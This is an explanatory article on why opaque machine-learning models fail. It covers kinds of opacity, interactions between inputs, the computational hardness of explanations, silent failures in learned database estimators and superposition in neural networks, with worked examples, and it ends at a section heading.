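# Why opaque machine learning models fail: internal complexity, outliers and poor generalisation

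## What an opaque model is and the three limitations

An opaque model, or black box, is a machine learning model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose computation they cannot follow. Examples include the neural networks that read X-ray images and the language models behind chatbots. Critics of such models point to three limitations: the computation is too complex for anyone to check, the model tends to predict unusual cases badly, and it can fail on data unlike the data it learned from. Some critics add that people must understand a model's mechanism, the internal steps by which it turns an input into an output, before they can find and correct its errors. However, simple, readable models also go wrong on unusual cases and unfamiliar data, so opacity may explain only part of a given failure, or none of it.

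### How a model gets its rule

Most of the models in question come from supervised learning. A developer collects cases, each consisting of an input and the correct answer: a photograph of a handwritten digit and the digit, say, or a patient's record and whether the patient survived. The developer sets some cases aside as test data and hands the rest, the training data, to a training algorithm. The algorithm starts with some rule *f*, compares its prediction *f(x)* for each input *x* with the correct answer *y*, and computes a number called the loss:

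$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *N* is the number of training cases and ℓ measures the error on one of them, for instance as the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the rule to make *L* small. The developer then runs the model on the test data, which was not used to adjust the rule. A model that had only memorised its training cases would do badly on the test data. Generalisation means giving correct outputs on cases outside the training data.

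A small example makes the adjusting concrete. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a series on mathematics, describes a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Its output is ten numbers, one for each digit, and the largest of them is the network's answer. Between input and output lie two "hidden" layers of 16 neurons each. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. In the first hidden layer it multiplies each of the 784 inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

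$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{784}x_{784} + b)$$

Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. The network has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 adjustable numbers. The training algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the loss, moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

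A random forest is made of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the input ("is the patient over 60?") that ends in a prediction. The algorithm builds several hundred trees, each from a random resample of the training cases and with a random subset of the features available at each question, and then combines their predictions by vote. A person could read one small tree, but the forest's answer depends on hundreds of them.

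Nobody knows how to write such rules by hand. People recognise a 7 at a glance, but they cannot say which combinations of 784 brightness values make a 7 across every slant and pen thickness. Training finds a rule that works but produces no explanation of it. When 3Blue1Brown displayed the learned weights of the digit network's first hidden layer, they looked almost random, although the network classified most images correctly. They did not look like detectors for short edges, which later layers could have combined into loops and strokes.

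Developers usually produce training and test data by splitting one collection at random, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). The test cases therefore come from the same source as the training cases, called the training distribution, and with the same frequencies. *Generalization*, course notes from Boston University, treats this shared source as a contract on which every statement about generalisation depends. A hospital breaks the contract if it trains a model on its adult patients and lends it to a children's clinic. Such a difference between the training distribution and the cases a model meets in use is called a distribution shift, and a good test score does not show that the model will perform well under one.

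### Kinds of opacity

People may be unable to follow a model's computation for unrelated reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in 2016, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of secrecy because its owner keeps the formula private. The documentation suggests that a person who had the formula could follow it.

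Disclosure would end the secrecy around COMPAS, and training or a hired expert can make up for a lack of expertise, but neither helps with opacity that comes from a model's scale. Anyone can print out the 13,002 numbers in the digit network, but the printout doesn't explain how the network works. Opacity from scale affects everyone equally, including the people who built the model, and it has persisted through a decade of research. Beisbart (2026) reports in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that computer scientists still have trouble explaining why a particular input leads an AI system to a particular output.

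*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) divides opacity from scale into two kinds, following the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. A model has *training opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot explain how the training data produced its parameters, the numbers set during training. This happens because learning algorithms are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order in which the cases arrive. A model has *inference opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. This happens because it has more parameters than human short-term memory can hold.

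A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. A network with only two weights is easy to read, yet after a million small adjustments nobody could say which training cases gave the weights their values. With an enormous decision tree, a person may be able to trace each question to the data by redoing the counts behind it, but nobody can understand the tree as a whole. The term "black box" ordinarily refers to a model with inference opacity, which is the kind that bears most directly on errors. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis wants to know what the model did with this patient's data, more than how the weights got their values.

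### What it takes for a model to be transparent

Lipton found that researchers used "transparency", the opposite of opacity, to mean several things. The strictest meaning is *simulatability*: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. The digit network fails this test because, although each step is easy, a person who took ten seconds per multiplication would need 36 hours to process a single image.

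*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can understand. A question in a decision tree such as "is diastolic blood pressure over 150?" meets this requirement, but nobody can tell what a weight of 0.37 between two hidden neurons means, even by working through the arithmetic.

Lipton's remaining notion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution. In 2016, they had no such proof for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses all three of Lipton's terms, but applies this one to models whose calculation from input to output can be examined, rather than to the training procedure.

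No family of models is transparent by nature, and Lipton said this applies even to decision trees and linear models, which are usually considered transparent. A doctor can follow a single prediction from a decision tree 20 questions deep, because any one patient passes through only 20 questions. But the full tree may have over a million end points, too many for anyone to survey. Lipton thought a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy tree or a linear model with very many inputs.

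The readable parts of a model can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated. Someone who understood the arithmetic could still wrongly conclude from a positive weight that vaccination causes flu.

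When a model is too complex to be transparent in any of these senses, researchers often use a separate method to explain the finished model's output. These post hoc explanations, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the answer, can be informative without revealing how the model works.

### Three limitations, of two kinds

Ghiringhelli (2021) wrote in *Interpretability of machine-learning models in physical sciences* that machine learning might have matured at predicting data statistically similar to the training data. He considered it still in its infancy in four respects: generalising to significantly different data, treating outliers, having one concept of interpretability that covers both simple equations and deep networks, and matching a model's complexity to that of the relationship it describes.

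The last two of the four items are closely related, so they are treated here as one limitation, making three in total. Ghiringhelli argued that if a simple law lies behind the data, a sound method should recover it, and that a more complex model is justified only where the relationship is itself more complex. A developer with no measure of interpretability can judge models only by accuracy, which doesn't show that a large network is unnecessarily complex when a one-line equation predicts equally well.

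His verdict dates from 2021, and the part about new data needs adjusting. Beisbart writes that some models now perform exceptionally well even on new data and that nobody fully understands why. Performance has improved, but it is less clear that we have become better at knowing when it will fail.

Ghiringhelli's list is a useful grouping but not a standard taxonomy. *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of methods that build scientific knowledge into models, pairs failure on unfamiliar data with the inability of black boxes to produce explainable hypotheses that fit existing theory. Computer scientists who work on explanation have a third list, which Hatherley and colleagues take from Riccardo Guidotti and coauthors. It omits outliers and new data and instead covers explaining a whole model, explaining a single output, inspecting a particular property of a model, and designing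 transparent models that perform well enough.

The grouping also combines different kinds of limitation. Excessive complexity is the same thing as opacity. It means that the people who use a model can't understand how it works, though the model may still be right every time. Bad predictions on outliers and unfamiliar data are errors, which any kind of model can make.

Newton's law of gravitation is about as transparent as a model can be, yet it fails outside certain conditions. Ghiringhelli cites it as very accurate within a "well-specified and understood" domain, beyond which physicists need general relativity. Nineteenth-century astronomers found evidence of this limit through observation, not from the formula, when they noticed that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from the calculated one. The transparent theory let them compute how much of the drift each of the other planets could account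 for and establish that some remained unexplained, which helped narrow down the source of the error.

Credit scoring offers a more everyday case. FICO, whose scores US lenders use to judge borrowers, trains its models by logistic regression, a linear method that outputs a probability, and has cited interpretability as a reason. Lipton observed that borrowers can nonetheless defeat the model. A customer who asks for higher credit limits and goes on spending as before improves their debt ratio and therefore their score, while their ability to repay stays where it was. If enough people do this, the score loses its predictive power. An analyst who can read the formula can foresee the problem, because the debt ratio is there in plain view with its weight beside it. With an opaque model the lender might well learn of it from unpaid loans. (The borrowers can read the formula too, of course, so transparency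 also makes the manipulation easier.)

In both examples, the model is not opaque, but it still fails. If it had been opaque, there would have been fewer ways to anticipate the failure or trace it afterwards. The examples do not show how much harm this would do, or whether understanding the mechanism is the only remedy.

### Outliers and out-of-distribution cases

Two of the three limitations concern cases that are unfamiliar to the model, and they differ in where those cases come from. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with cats. If the normal source of data is cats, a LaPerm is an outlier because it comes from that source but is a rare breed. A dog is out-of-distribution in the broad sense because it comes from a different source. A newly bred kind of cat falls in between because the source itself has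 changed.

Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, note that some researchers treat "outlier", "anomaly", "novelty" and "out-of-distribution" as interchangeable. Hojjati and colleagues themselves use "out-of-distribution" only for inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data, such as a flower shown to a classifier of animals. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also applies the term to inputs whose feature values lie outside the training set. Ghiringhelli uses "outlier" in another sense, for a data point that does not fit the relationship the model is learning, which in physics may indicate a second mechanism. A material with a surprising conductivity is an outlier in this sense even if its composition, the model's input, is ordinary.

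The border between the rare and the foreign is blurred, and the mathematics makes plain why. Ruff and colleagues define the set of anomalies as

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x \mid p^{+}(x) \le \tau\}$$

where *p*⁺(*x*) is the probability density of *x* under the normal source and τ is a threshold that someone has to choose. The LaPerm and the dog both land in this set. Because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same, Ruff and colleagues gave up the distinction for the rest of their review. The model's position is no better. If one cat in 100,000 belongs to a certain breed, a random training set of 10,000 cats has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The breed comes from the right source, and the model has still never met it.

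Inputs also vary in how unusual they are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades distorted images by how much the distortion changes behaviour, and finds four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. People do no better than chance on the extreme group, so a model's failure there should hardly count against it.

A distribution shift can occur even when every new case resembles one in the training data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models that people can read, describes a shift in which the data cover the full range of cases but with distorted frequencies. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5 per cent of ordinary patients and on 30 per cent of patients with a rare condition, who make up 1 per cent of the training and test data. Its test error is 5.25 per cent. At a specialist clinic where 40 per cent of patients have the condition, its error is 15 per cent, although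 every patient there resembles someone in the training data.

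## How size and interaction inside a model hide its errors

A developer can read every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to say how the network will respond to a new case. This is partly because the network is large and partly because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so nobody can work out what the model does by studying its inputs one at a time. An error may therefore occur only for a combination of values that no one has examined.

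### An interaction between two inputs

Two neurons are enough to produce an interaction:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1) = |x_1 - x_2|$$

Each term is a rectified linear unit, a common type of neuron that outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. At (3, 1) the first neuron is on, the second is off, and the output is 2. Raising *x*₁ to 4 raises the output to 3. At (1, 3) the second neuron is on instead and the output is again 2, but raising *x*₁ to 2 lowers the output to 1.

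Suppose an analyst measures the importance of *x*₁ by the average effect of a small increase in it. If the data are symmetric, so that (1, 3) appears as often as (3, 1), the rises and falls in the output cancel, and the analyst would wrongly conclude from the zero average that *x*₁ is irrelevant. If the inputs were temperatures on two sides of a metal part and the output measured strain, an engineer might therefore remove one of the two sensors.

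Other summaries would prevent this mistake. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, is 1. A partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output at each value of one input, would also show that *x*₁ matters. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the average output is 2 at *x*₁ = 0, falls to 1 at *x*₁ = 2 and returns to 2 at *x*₁ = 4. But this U-shaped curve is wrong for many individual cases. When *x*₂ is 4, for example, the output keeps falling as *x*₁ rises from 0 to 4.

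Partial dependence plots can fail completely too. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, generated 1,000 cases from the rule

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\,[x_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if *x*₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A one-unit increase in *x*₂ therefore raises *y* by 5 in half the cases and lowers it by 5 in the other half. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on the data, and its partial dependence plot for *x*₂ was nearly flat. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns engineers about the same cancellation.

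Goldstein and colleagues addressed this by drawing a separate curve for each case instead of one average curve. The curves for *x*₂ split into a rising group and a falling group. They also applied the method to a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The age of the homes hardly seemed to matter on average, but the individual curves showed that greater age raised the predicted price in neighbourhoods where homes had many rooms and lowered it where they had few, with differences of up to about 14 per cent of the price range.

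Drawing these curves doesn't require looking inside the model, so interaction does not make a fault undetectable from outside, but it does make the search longer. Individual curves show that something changes the effect of an input, but not what. Goldstein and colleagues found the role of the number of rooms by colouring the curves according to that variable. A model with 130 inputs has 8,385 pairs and 357,760 triples that might interact, whereas someone who can read the rule above sees the condition on *x*₃ immediately.

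### How the number of cases grows

A network of rectified linear units is a collection of linear formulas, one for each pattern of neurons that are on or off. The two-neuron example has four conceivable patterns, but both neurons can never be on together, and both are off only when the inputs are equal. That leaves two easily read formulas, *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁.

A network with *n* rectified linear units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. If the 32 hidden neurons of the digit network described earlier were rectified linear units, it could have up to about 4.3 billion patterns, each with its own formula for computing the output from the 784 pixel values.

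Arranging neurons in many layers raises the possible number of formulas much faster than adding neurons to one layer. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites a lower bound on the number of linear regions, the areas of input space that each have one formula, that a network can have at best. For a network with *d* inputs and *k* hidden layers of widths *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the bound is

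$$\Big\lfloor \tfrac{w_1}{d} \Big\rfloor \times \dots \times \Big\lfloor \tfrac{w_{k-1}}{d} \Big\rfloor \times \left[ \binom{w_k}{0} + \binom{w_k}{1} + \dots + \binom{w_k}{d} \right]$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

Two networks can each have two inputs and 537 parameters but different numbers of layers. The first has a single hidden layer of 134 neurons. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 134 lines divide a plane into at most 9,046 regions. The second has eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, and by the formula it can reach at least 4⁷ × 37 = 606,208 regions.

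Trained networks have far fewer activation patterns than these maximums. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves an upper bound on the average number of patterns in a network before training. In its experiments, the number stayed far below the theoretical maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more patterns would help. 2ⁿ is therefore a poor estimate of a real network's complexity. The true number can still be too large to list. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) considered a full enumeration prohibitive and estimated the number by sampling.

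Ten thousand test images can cover at most 10,000 patterns, so if a network has a million patterns, at least 99 per cent of its formulas go untested. Most of the untested formulas may be harmless, because the output of such a network cannot jump at the border between two regions and neighbouring formulas often give similar answers. But a good test score is little evidence of how the network behaves in a small region that no test case reached.

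The number of combinations grows in a similar way in a forest of decision trees. A tree that asks three questions in a row has eight end points, so 100 such trees have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of end points, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most of these combinations are contradictory, for instance because they require a patient to be both under 40 and over 60. A reader with enough time could still trace one prediction through its 300 questions, but would have to go through the trees again to learn how the prediction would change for a slightly older patient with slightly lower blood pressure.

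### How hard explanations are to compute

Computers could in principle do the reading for us. Researchers have therefore asked how much work a computer needs to answer simple questions about a model's output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, illustrate the questions with a journal that lets a machine accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask:

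- What is the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted?
- Which few features were enough for rejection whatever the rest of the paper contained? (More than ten pages and a font below 11 points, say.)
- Of all possible papers that share certain features with this one, how many does the model accept?

For a linear model with yes-or-no inputs, it is easy to find the smallest change that reverses a decision. A computer ranks the features by value and removes them from the top until the decision changes. Suppose a paper clears the threshold by 7 points, and its three most valuable features are worth 5, 3 and 1. Removing the first two reverses the decision. A neural network with interactions has no such ranking, because the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are removed with it.

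To check whether ten of a linear model's 130 features are enough to determine its output, a computer can set each of the other 120 to its least favourable value and calculate the output once. In a neural network, the least favourable value of one input may depend on all the others, so the 120 inputs may have to be tested in combination. If each is a yes-or-no input, there are about 10³⁶ combinations.

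*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles, which combine the votes of several simpler models. The table shows both sets of results. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries name classes of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

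| Question about one output | Linear model | Decision tree | Forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters it? | fast | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other inputs give it? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

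For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may take very long to find one. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a proposed counterexample. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution is hard, and #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions.

The table mostly supports the common view that linear models and trees are easier to explain than networks, with two exceptions. A forest falls into the same class as a neural network on every question, even though its individual trees are readable. Linear models, supposedly the most transparent, are as hard as networks on the counting question when the answer must be exact. Barceló and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network.

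Barceló and colleagues also found that depth matters. Finding the smallest change is already NP-complete for networks with few layers. Using a finer measure of difficulty, and relying on an unproven assumption about that measure, they showed that the problem is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

Bassan and colleagues later found that a vote between just two linear models is enough to make explanation hard. In a forest of decision trees, the explanation problems remain hard even if every tree has a small fixed size, but a computer can solve several of them quickly if there are only a few trees.

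Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied neural additive models, which people can partly read. Each input passes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. Without interactions between inputs, a computer can find the smallest set of inputs that settles an output by running a verification program, which proves statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues proved that once each small network may combine some fixed number of inputs, the problem becomes as hard as it is for networks in general.

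They also found two ways to recover it. One is to limit how much the interacting groups of inputs overlap. The other is to use a stricter test of which inputs are enough to settle the answer. They illustrate this test with a model that has three yes-or-no inputs. One part of the model scores *x*₁ and *x*₂ together, another scores *x*₂ and *x*₃, and a positive total means "yes". When *x*₁ and *x*₃ are both 1, the parts give −2 and 3 if *x*₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 if *x*₂ is 1. The total is 1 either way, so *x*₁ and *x*₃ are enough to settle the answer. The stricter test uses the worst value of each part, −2 and −2. Their total is −4, so *x*₂ has to be included in the explanation too. Explanations found this way can be longer than necessary, but the inputs they list are always enough. On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues' methods gave much smaller explanations than the standard algorithms,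 and the models with interactions were considerably more accurate than additive models without them.

Analysing neurons instead of inputs is also difficult. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the search for circuits, small groups of neurons that reproduce some behaviour of the whole network. Finding the smallest circuit for a single input is NP-complete, and finding one that works for every possible input is harder still. Approximate answers are also hard to find, and the problem remains in shallow networks. The gap between one input and all inputs may help explain why a circuit that matches the network on researchers' test cases sometimes fails on others. It is feasible to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, perhaps along with some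 superfluous ones.

All of these are worst-case results. On standard assumptions, no method is fast for every model in the class, but this does not show that a particular trained network is hard to explain. Some problems that are hard in general are manageable in practice. For example, finding the best short list of if-then rules for a set of data is computationally hard, yet *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that an algorithm called CORELS did it for a set of Florida court records in under a minute. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results should not discourage attempts to interpret networks, and that existing solvers for NP-complete problems might handle some of the searches. But they also think the evidence so far is against trained networks having a structure that makes the ideal searches easy.

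The results also concern computing time, which differs from human understanding. Speed here is judged relative to the size of the tree, so a computer can quickly find the smallest input change that alters the output of a tree far too large for a person to survey. Barceló and colleagues therefore offer their measure as a formal stand-in for interpretability rather than a definition of it.

An explanation shows a reviewer why a model produced an output, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the output is wrong. For example, an editor who learns that a model rejected a submission because of its font size can see that the rule is a bad one. When exact explanations take too long to compute, the editor has to rely on approximate ones, which come with no guarantee and may give the wrong reason.

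### Faults without an error message

A trained model usually returns a plausible number even when there was a mistake in its training, so programmers don't get the crash or warning they are used to from other software. Engineers call this a silent failure. Suppose a bug scrambles one column of the training data. The training algorithm will give that column little weight because it no longer predicts anything. If other columns carry similar information, the test score may drop by only a fraction of a point, and nobody will notice.

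Wang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, describe such problems in databases in detail. Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many rows will match and chooses a plan accordingly. A bad estimate can make the query run orders of magnitude slower. Wang and colleagues compared five machine learning estimation methods with nine traditional ones on four real data sets.

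The learned methods were more accurate in almost every comparison as long as the data stayed the same, but they also behaved illogically. In one case, when the researchers narrowed a query's range from 320–800 to 340–740, the true number of matching rows fell, as it had to, but the estimate from a model made of decision trees rose by 60.8 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then wrote down five rules that any estimator should obey:

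1. A narrower query never gets a higher estimate.
2. If a query is split in two, the estimates for the parts add up to the estimate for the whole.
3. The same query always gets the same estimate.
4. A query that covers all the data matches every row.
5. A query for an impossible range, such as values above 100 and below 10, matches none.

Three of the five learned methods failed every rule except the third. A fourth, Naru, failed the first three. It uses random sampling, and when the researchers ran one query 2,000 times, its estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992, while the correct answer was 1,036. Only DeepDB, which combines simple histograms by addition and multiplication, satisfied all five rules.

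DeepDB behaved sensibly but was not the most accurate method. On the largest data set, with 11.6 million rows, its worst estimate was off by a factor of 5,086, compared with 16 for Naru. The worst estimate from PostgreSQL, a widely used database with a traditional estimator, was off by a factor of about 100,000. Traditional methods often made larger errors, but engineers knew when to expect them. For example, an estimator that treats columns as independent will go wrong when the columns are related.

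Wang and colleagues expected the causes of errors in the opaque models to be hard to find. A bug in the stage where developers choose the training settings might go unnoticed, because the model would still train and might pass all its tests. Such a bug could have serious consequences, since different settings changed the worst error of a single method by a factor of up to 100,000 in their experiments. When a model produces a very bad estimate, developers can't easily tell whether the code has a bug, the training data has a fault, or the model does badly on that case.

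Even so, the researchers found the broken rules without understanding how any of the models worked. They knew what a correct estimator must do and ran queries to see whether the models did it. Some repairs are also simple, such as a line of code that returns zero for an impossible range. But the checks did not show why the estimate rose by 60.8 per cent, or which other queries had the same problem.

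Secrecy can make errors even harder to trace for users outside the company that built a model. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality figures from a model owned by the company BreezoMeter. Rudin recounts that the model rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. Outsiders had no way to find the cause of the mistake. Rudin argues that adding a separate model to explain the first is not always a solution, because developers then have two models to troubleshoot.

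### Entanglement

Interaction concerns a finished model, but a related problem arises whenever developers change a model and retrain it. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". If the pattern of values in one input changes, retraining may alter the weights on all the others.

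For example, suppose a linear model learns to estimate a room's temperature from two equally reliable thermometers. It will give each a weight of about 0.5. If the first thermometer deteriorates and its typical error doubles, retraining will change the weights to about 0.2 and 0.8. The second thermometer works exactly as before, but its weight has grown by more than half, so any fault it develops later will cause a larger error in the estimate.

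Even the transparent thermometer model is entangled, so opacity doesn't cause entanglement, but it does affect what developers can do about it. With the thermometer model, they can compare the two weights before and after retraining to see how each changed. If they retrain the digit network, all 13,002 numbers may change, and they can't tell from those changes which images the network now classifies differently. They can only run the old and new versions on the same images and compare the results. Wang and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for databases, where a company that adopts a more accurate estimator cannot easily tell its customers which queries the upgrade will affect.

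### Errors in the input

A model with many inputs also gives people more opportunities to enter something incorrectly. Rudin's example is the court program COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. If a clerk mistypes each entry with a probability of 1 per cent, and mistakes are independent of each other, the probability of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

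Rudin compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences, and that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. If each entry on a form had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of the much longer COMPAS forms would contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

The 1 per cent rate is an assumption, and an error in a form does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the mistyped answer may have little or no effect on the score. But Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, mention prominent cases in which incorrect COMPAS entries led to a denial of parole, and they blame the secrecy of the formula for making such entries difficult to check.

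COMPAS is opaque mainly because its workings are secret, and the experts who designed it did not use a standard machine learning algorithm. If it were published, a defendant could correct a mistyped entry, recompute the score and see the difference. A defendant could do the same with a published neural network, since anyone can run a network without understanding it. Understanding the model would help the defendant decide which entries to check first. A readable formula shows which answers carry the most weight, but with a network the defendant would have to change the entries one by one and then in combination, because their effects interact.

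## What the parts of a neural network represent

A large network would be much easier to check if every neuron represented one recognisable thing. A reviewer who doubted a prediction could see from the active neurons what the model had taken into account. Some neurons do work this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms of networks, mentions text networks from the mid-2010s in which single neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

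Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several things with no obvious connection. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron was active both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. If this neuron is active on a picture that the network gets wrong, a reviewer can't tell from the neuron alone whether the network detected something cat-like or something car-like. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same layer can contain both clear and polysemantic neurons, so finding a few readable neurons doesn't mean the others in the layer are readable.

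### Three features in two numbers

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features have to share neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, or the quantity inside the model that represents that property.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, each input *x* was a list of five numbers standing for five features, some more important than others. The network had to squeeze the five numbers into two and then restore them:

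$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here *h* is the pair of stored numbers, *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and *x̂* is the network's reconstruction of *x*. The loss gave more weight to errors on important features. The researchers then varied the sparsity of the features, meaning how rarely each one was present.

When every feature was present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. As the features were made sparser, it switched abruptly to storing more than two, which caused some interference between them.

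A case with three features and two stored numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Let the network assign each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features present. It restores a feature by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing a negative result with zero.

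| Features present | Stored pair | Restored values of *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| *x*₂ | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network restores any one of the three features perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, it gets them half right, and when all three are present, they cancel out and it restores nothing.

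Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. A network that stores only *x*₁ and *x*₂ and always outputs zero for *x*₃ has an average squared error of *p*. With all three in superposition, the error is 0.5 when exactly two are present and 3 when all of them are, which gives an average of

$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

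At *p* = 0.1 this is 0.0165, about a sixth of the other network's 0.1. At *p* = 0.5 it is 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the other network, so sharing is worse.

Each of the two stored numbers behaves like a polysemantic neuron. The first equals *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₃, so it responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 could come from *x*₂ or *x*₃. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the axes set by the architecture need not line up with the directions that represent features after training, so one axis can respond to several features.

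Sharing creates errors that are hard to spot from a list of features. If *x*₁ is fully present and the other two are faint, at 0.4 each, the network outputs 0.6 for *x*₁ and zero for the others. The faint features have weakened *x*₁ without appearing in the output. Elhage and colleagues found evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Interference of this sort is a plausible mechanism for such attacks.

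The network also becomes harder to repair. A developer who wants it to ignore *x*₁ might hold the first stored number at zero. This removes *x*₁, but the network then restores *x*₂ and *x*₃ as 0.75 instead of 1.

Superposition works in a large network only if very few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives three conditions: there must be far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features. A layer with 100 neurons and 1,000 features, five of them active at a time, would have about 8 trillion possible combinations. Interference depends on which features are active together, so a developer who tested the 1,000 features one by one would miss it.

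*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But training takes safety into account only as far as the loss reflects it, so a sign of a rare but deadly disease might well share a direction with other features.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that a small network can compute with features while they are in superposition. Their example was the absolute value, which the two neurons in the earlier example of interaction computed for *x*₁ − *x*₂. These results show that superposition can happen and under what conditions, but not that it is why neurons in large networks are polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct, and superposition as a possible cause of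 some of the polysemantic neurons that researchers see.

### Separating the features again

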